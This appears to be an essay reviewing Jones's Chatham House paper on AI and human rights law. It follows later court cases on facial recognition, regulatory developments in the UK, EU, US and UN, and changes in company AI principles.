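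Jones finds that companies' own reviews of AI commonly fall short in transparency, scope, effect and duration. Companies publish general commitments more readily than the risks they have found. NEC did much the same in Bridges when it described the care taken over its training data but withheld the data. Some reviews also cover only a few issues, such as bias and privacy, so an accurate and unbiased system could pass even if it frightened people away from demonstrations.

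It is often unclear whether a company's review changes anything, although due diligence would require a seller to reduce any bias it found. Finally, many reviews appear to stop once the product is ready, so the company never learns what happens when a customer lowers the threshold or enlarges the watchlist. Jones gives examples rather than a survey, so her criticisms show what to look for in a review but not how many companies have these problems.

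### Whether the law permits facial recognition

Liberty, which supported Bridges, argues that facial recognition breaches everyone's human rights and that governments should ban it. Jones calls such statements a "shorthand". In her view, the technology breaches human rights law as police and companies commonly set it up, with mass capture and storage of personal data, but the law does not require a ban if the technology is properly constrained and there are good safety or security reasons for using it.

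In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights tested this view on a much harsher use of the technology. According to the entry on the case in Inimõigustegiid, an Estonian guide to human rights, Russian police found pictures online of a man protesting alone in the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist. He said they identified him by facial recognition, then used live cameras to find and arrest him several days later. The court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It said police need detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, especially when it is live.

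By asking for safeguards, the judges implied that some uses can be lawful. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, likewise reads the ruling as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inherently inconsistent with fundamental rights. But better rules would not have made the Russian police's actions lawful, because the judges also found no "pressing social need" to use facial recognition on a peaceful protester.

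London's Metropolitan Police won a case in April 2026. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker whom the police stopped near London Bridge in 2024 after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. They questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They challenged the policy that the force adopted later that year, which restricts live facial recognition to three situations:

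- places with high levels of crime or where missing people are likely to be;
- security operations, such as those at major events;
- places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be.

The policy also sets criteria for who may go on a watchlist, so it addresses both faults found in *Bridges*, and the High Court dismissed the claim in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

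The claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They accepted that the police may use the technology in principle, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The Metropolitan Police announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that its policy complied with human rights law, a broader claim than the judges had to consider. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the judgment, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial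 use of facial recognition*, that an appeal was planned.

These rulings don't contradict Jones's claim, since none of them holds that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. But the outcomes of the two British human rights challenges depended mainly on how well the police had written their rules. The judges in those cases did not weigh a continuing policy against its effect on everyone the cameras scan, so the campaigners' strongest argument remains untested. Liberty may also be right about policy even if it is wrong about the law, because human rights law only sets a minimum. A parliament can ban a technology that it allows, as some American states have done for certain uses and the EU has partly done in its AI Act.

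### Reading emotions

Privacy, expression and assembly are all rights that a state may limit. Suppose a police force added software that judged from people's faces whether they were angry. Jones thinks using emotion recognition to identify suspects, or to monitor employees or students, would probably breach the right to privacy. She notes that the science of detecting emotions is still unsettled. The usual proportionality test still works here, because a measure that often gives wrong answers does little to achieve the aim meant to justify it.

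The test does not work when the system affects what people think, because freedom of thought is an absolute right and Jones admits its limits are unclear. A court would outlaw ordinary advertising if it counted every attempt to sway people's feelings as an interference, but counting only something close to brainwashing would permit billboards that adapt to the moods of passers-by.

UN bodies have begun to fill the gap. The special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief issued guidance on freedom of thought in 2021, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child has called for a ban on using emotional analytics on children. Some campaigners want to prohibit all emotion recognition except for health, research and helping disabled people. Such a ban would need careful drafting, because since 2022 EU law has required new vehicles to detect drowsy or distracted drivers. Legislators can at least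 decide what to prohibit before anyone brings a case, which a court cannot do.

### Harm to many people

Facial recognition shows why, as Jones warns, individual complaints work poorly for mass harms. The Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned in South Wales did not know they had been scanned, and so could not complain. Those who suspect it may have no proof. Bridges could sue because the police chose not to dispute that the cameras had captured his image. According to an article on the ruling, *European Court of Human Rights*, Glukhin could hardly prove that the Russian police had used facial recognition, but the Strasbourg judges inferred it because nothing else explained how quickly the police had identified him.

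Jones wants ombudsmen, national human rights institutions and campaign groups to have the means to support the group complaints she recommends. A group can share the cost of gathering evidence. But if judges refuse to add up the slight effects on each person, a thousand people complaining together about one afternoon's scanning may do no better than Bridges did alone. They would have a better chance challenging the policy or the statute behind the system, as the SyRI coalition did.

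A private company's system may have no statutory basis. In July 2022 Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner that the supermarket chain Southern Co-op was scanning the faces of all its customers with technology from the company Facewatch. The commissioner can enforce data protection law, and can examine the whole system without waiting for a shopper to prove serious harm.

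## What the paper asks of states and companies, and what they have done since

Jones ends her paper with six recommendations to companies and eleven to governments, and adds lists for international organisations, for campaigners and academics, and for investors. She proposes no deadlines or penalties. Fifteen of the seventeen recommendations to companies and governments fall into six groups, according to what they would change.

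| | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Commit to all human rights from the top; hire human rights specialists for AI ethics teams | Train officials; bring human rights advocates into discussions of AI; educate the public and schools |
| Due diligence | Carry out human rights due diligence and create structures for acting on what it finds | Make technical standards, impact assessments and audits take account of human rights; oversee assessments and audits |
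| Procurement | | Give purchasing teams expertise in AI and human rights; set conditions in contracts |
| Regulation | | Consider rules that cover every sector; fund human rights bodies and regulators; work with other governments on how the law applies |
| Transparency | Let people find out how AI contributed to a decision about them | Ensure the same for all uses of AI |
| Remedy | Set up a way to complain about such decisions | Provide a remedy for alleged breaches |

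The other two recommendations are that companies keep promoting AI ethics while recognising human rights law alongside it, and that governments encourage AI that benefits society widely and serves the UN's development goals.

Jones thinks rule-writers overlooked human rights partly because no specialists were present, so much of her list concerns who takes part in decisions. Hiring specialists may achieve little if nobody has to act on their advice. Jones acknowledges that company boards typically want a simple "stop" or "go", which an assessment of human rights risks can seldom provide. She therefore asks for commitment from leaders and for structures that let staff raise risks and get them dealt with.

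Procurement is probably the easiest of these changes for a government, because it can set contract terms without passing a law. Amsterdam has written contracts that require suppliers of algorithms to explain what data they use and how they counteract bias. South Wales Police could have used such a clause when NEC refused to release details of its training data. Governments also need to check what they have already bought. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that six failed its standards on matters such as privacy, bias and management. But government contracts don't protect people whose employer or bank uses AI.

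Jones is less firm on legislation in her list of recommendations than in the rest of the paper. Her chapter on processes describes "an urgent need for governments to devise regulation" that stops companies infringing rights and gives victims a remedy, while the list asks governments only to "consider cross-cutting regulation". The two passages are compatible, since a government could urgently regulate one sector at a time, but Jones warns that sector-specific rules may miss risks that span sectors, such as those from AI in workplaces. The British government had already met this recommendation when she made it, since by her own account it had considered cross-cutting regulation and announced in July 2022 that it preferred an approach without new statutes.

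### The paper's reception

Direct responses to the paper are hard to trace. The Living Library reproduced an extract, and Jones restated her case for the Carnegie Council six weeks after publication. Neither shows that an official took her advice or that a critic disputed it.

Several later measures resemble Jones's recommendations, but others had proposed similar things before her. The British parliamentary committee that came closest to her position was advised by Karen Yeung, its special adviser, whose 2019 work Jones had cited. Any similarities between the committee's report and Jones's paper could come from Yeung or from ideas that most specialists in the field share.

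In a speech in March 2025, Jones named human rights as one of several legal regimes that apply to AI, and stressed innovation. She was speaking in her official role at the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), so the speech doesn't show that she had changed her mind since writing the paper.

### Britain

Jones singled out the UK and the US for neglecting human rights. In July 2024 a new British government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not follow quickly. A witness told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government's plan for AI opportunities set ambitious goals for adoption but did not mention human rights. The 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, contained no AI Bill, according to Glitch's *AI: Regulating For Rights*. Ministers announced a "Regulating for Growth Bill"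 instead.

The cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of twelve MPs and peers, then argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) for a law based on human rights. It had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, including one about the regulators on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it.

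The committee found that British law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, so that responsibility falls on the user and not the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release. The government's AI Security Institute does test models, but only with the developers' consent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the remedy its members propose, an AI Bill with these main parts:

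- a duty of due diligence on everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk;
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- outright bans on some uses, with the details left to a public consultation;
- a duty to tell people when a system that may significantly affect them is in use, and how;
- a single independent regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing.

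The committee's proposals are considerably stronger than Jones's. She asks companies to carry out due diligence, while the committee would make it compulsory for both developers and their customers. Under such a law, a company in NEC's position would have its own legal duties and could not leave responsibility for its software to the police. Jones also asks for better funding for existing regulators. The committee wants a single new regulator because nobody coordinates the existing ones across the whole of AI. The DRCF, which Jones runs, brings together only four regulators and cannot direct them.

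The proposed bans would also settle some questions that Jones leaves to courts and legislators. They cover subliminal techniques and "emotional inference", according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). The committee would also prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". This ban would apply human rights to catastrophic risks, which Jones hardly mentions. It would be difficult to enforce because a regulator would have to recognise such a system before its release, and preferably before anyone built it.

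The Joint Committee on Human Rights can only recommend, and the government had two months to reply. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and the committee's final witness, wrote to a different committee on 23 September that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The deadline for replying to the human rights committee passed on 14 November without a response, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. The letter's ten signatories, who included the heads of Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, took the silence as a possible sign that the government systematically overlooks human rights when it deals with AI. A late reply is weak evidence of that, but by then more than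 two years had passed since the promise of legislation.

In October, ministers also proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later, Business Quarter reported that the government would seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

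So the government is willing to regulate AI, but mainly for security. Some of the powers that requires are also needed to protect human rights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which starts from safety and public trust, also finds gaps in the state's power to examine models and stop dangerous ones, and in liability and redress. But a power to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not help a jobseeker find out why a program rejected her. She needs the rules on disclosure and complaints that the human rights committee proposed.

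Putting international agreement first is also an odd reason for delay, because the UK has already signed a treaty on AI and human rights. Rijo reports that the UK has not ratified the treaty. The human rights committee wants the AI Bill to give it full effect.

### The Council of Europe treaty

That treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Negotiations were under way when Jones wrote, and she expected them to clarify how human rights apply to AI. The UK, the US and the European Union were among the first to sign when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Signing did not bind them, and the convention needed five ratifications to enter into force.

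The convention takes the approach Jones recommends. It adds no new human rights, but requires its members to make sure that public bodies respect existing ones when they use AI, and to provide remedies for people whose rights are violated through its use. It is weaker on companies, because each member may choose either to apply the convention's obligations to them directly or to deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". National defence falls outside the convention, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Access Now criticises these exceptions, among others. They would matter a great deal for surveillance, because governments have a strong motive to use AI for it and can easily claim that it protects national security.

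### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in making Jones's recommendations compulsory, though it has since delayed or cut back some of the resulting rules. Its AI Act became law in 2024. Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who is likely to be harmed and how, and explain what they will do if that happens, including how people can complain. They must also send the results of the assessment to a regulator.

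The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Finnish lender that refused credit on the basis of statistics about other people would probably have to do such an assessment today. An ordinary private employer that buys recruitment software would not have to, though the supplier must manage the software's risks to fundamental rights. Jones wants due diligence from every company whose AI may affect human rights, so even the EU's duty covers only part of what she asks for.

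The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Days before that, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delayed duties include the assessments under Article 27, so public bodies and lenders can keep adopting these systems without an assessment in the meantime.

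Jones thought the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a directive on corporate due diligence "would be transformative", but the EU has since weakened it. The version that passed in 2024 applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In December 2025 the EU's legislators agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability, which would have helped victims sue, and put off compliance until 2029.

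These thresholds are poorly suited to AI because a company with a few hundred staff can build a model that millions of people use. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a business should do more if its work can cause more damage, but the directive applies to companies based on size alone. It therefore doesn't cover a small European developer, however serious the risks its model creates.

### The United States

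Jones found developments in Washington slightly encouraging. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, had brought the language of rights into American discussions of AI, though it did not build directly on international human rights law. Congress was also considering an Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required larger organisations to assess the impact of significant automated decisions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, a week before Chatham House published her paper.

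The American government has since moved further from what Jones recommends. It signed the Council of Europe treaty under President Biden, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. That September, Trump's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Americans can still rely on domestic law, as the Houston teachers did, and Jones notes that the Federal Trade Commission had promised to use existing consumer and credit laws against biased algorithms. But no federal policy makes international human rights law the baseline, and her plan needs American cooperation most because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

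### The United Nations

Jones makes two main requests to the UN and other international organisations. They should adopt a companion to the UN Guiding Principles that explains what states and companies must do about AI, written so that software engineers can use it. And they should create a standing forum where technology companies, human rights specialists and the bodies that write technical standards meet regularly.

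UN officials and experts have produced much of the guidance that a companion document would contain. The human rights office's B-Tech project, which Jones praises, explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies and has extended its work to generative AI. In May 2025 the UN's working group on business and human rights reported on how states and businesses buy and use AI, and on remedies for the people it harms (United Nations 2025). Sanchez-Graells points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the report addresses organisations that buy AI, not those that develop it.

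B-Tech's papers and the working group's report express the views of officials and independent experts, and neither is what Jones asked for. The Guiding Principles carry weight because governments endorsed them unanimously. According to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), the working group found a shift from voluntary guidance to binding law, but judged the new laws fragmented, with very broad exceptions and no universal "red lines". A companion document could at least give legislators a common text to work from.

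The request for a forum has fared better. Late in 2023, Wilton Park held a one-off, three-day meeting on human rights and new technology for governments, companies, campaigners and academics (Wilton Park, 2024). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to companies and campaigners as well as governments and has sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Human rights are one item on its long agenda, alongside subjects such as safety and poorer countries' access to AI. Jones wanted engineers and human rights specialists to work through the details together, and a large diplomatic meeting may not allow much of that.

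### Companies

A company can easily change a voluntary promise, as Google has done. When Jones wrote her paper, Google's AI principles ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the list of uses it would not pursue, which had also included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google now promises instead to use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its AI in line with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

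The revised principles are closer to Jones's recommendations in one respect, because they mention due diligence. But Google replaced a ban on certain categories of product, which outsiders could check, with a commitment that depends on the company's own judgement, and it needed nobody's permission to do so.

Microsoft is a better example of a company acting after a sale. Jones cites its 2022 template for assessing AI as an example of too narrow a review. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened another review, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence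 ministry.

Unlike many of the reviews Jones criticises, this one concerned a system in use and led Microsoft to withdraw services from a government customer. But journalists found the problem first, although due diligence should have led Microsoft to look for it. Withdrawing the services was also only part of a remedy as Jones defines it, which includes redress for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.
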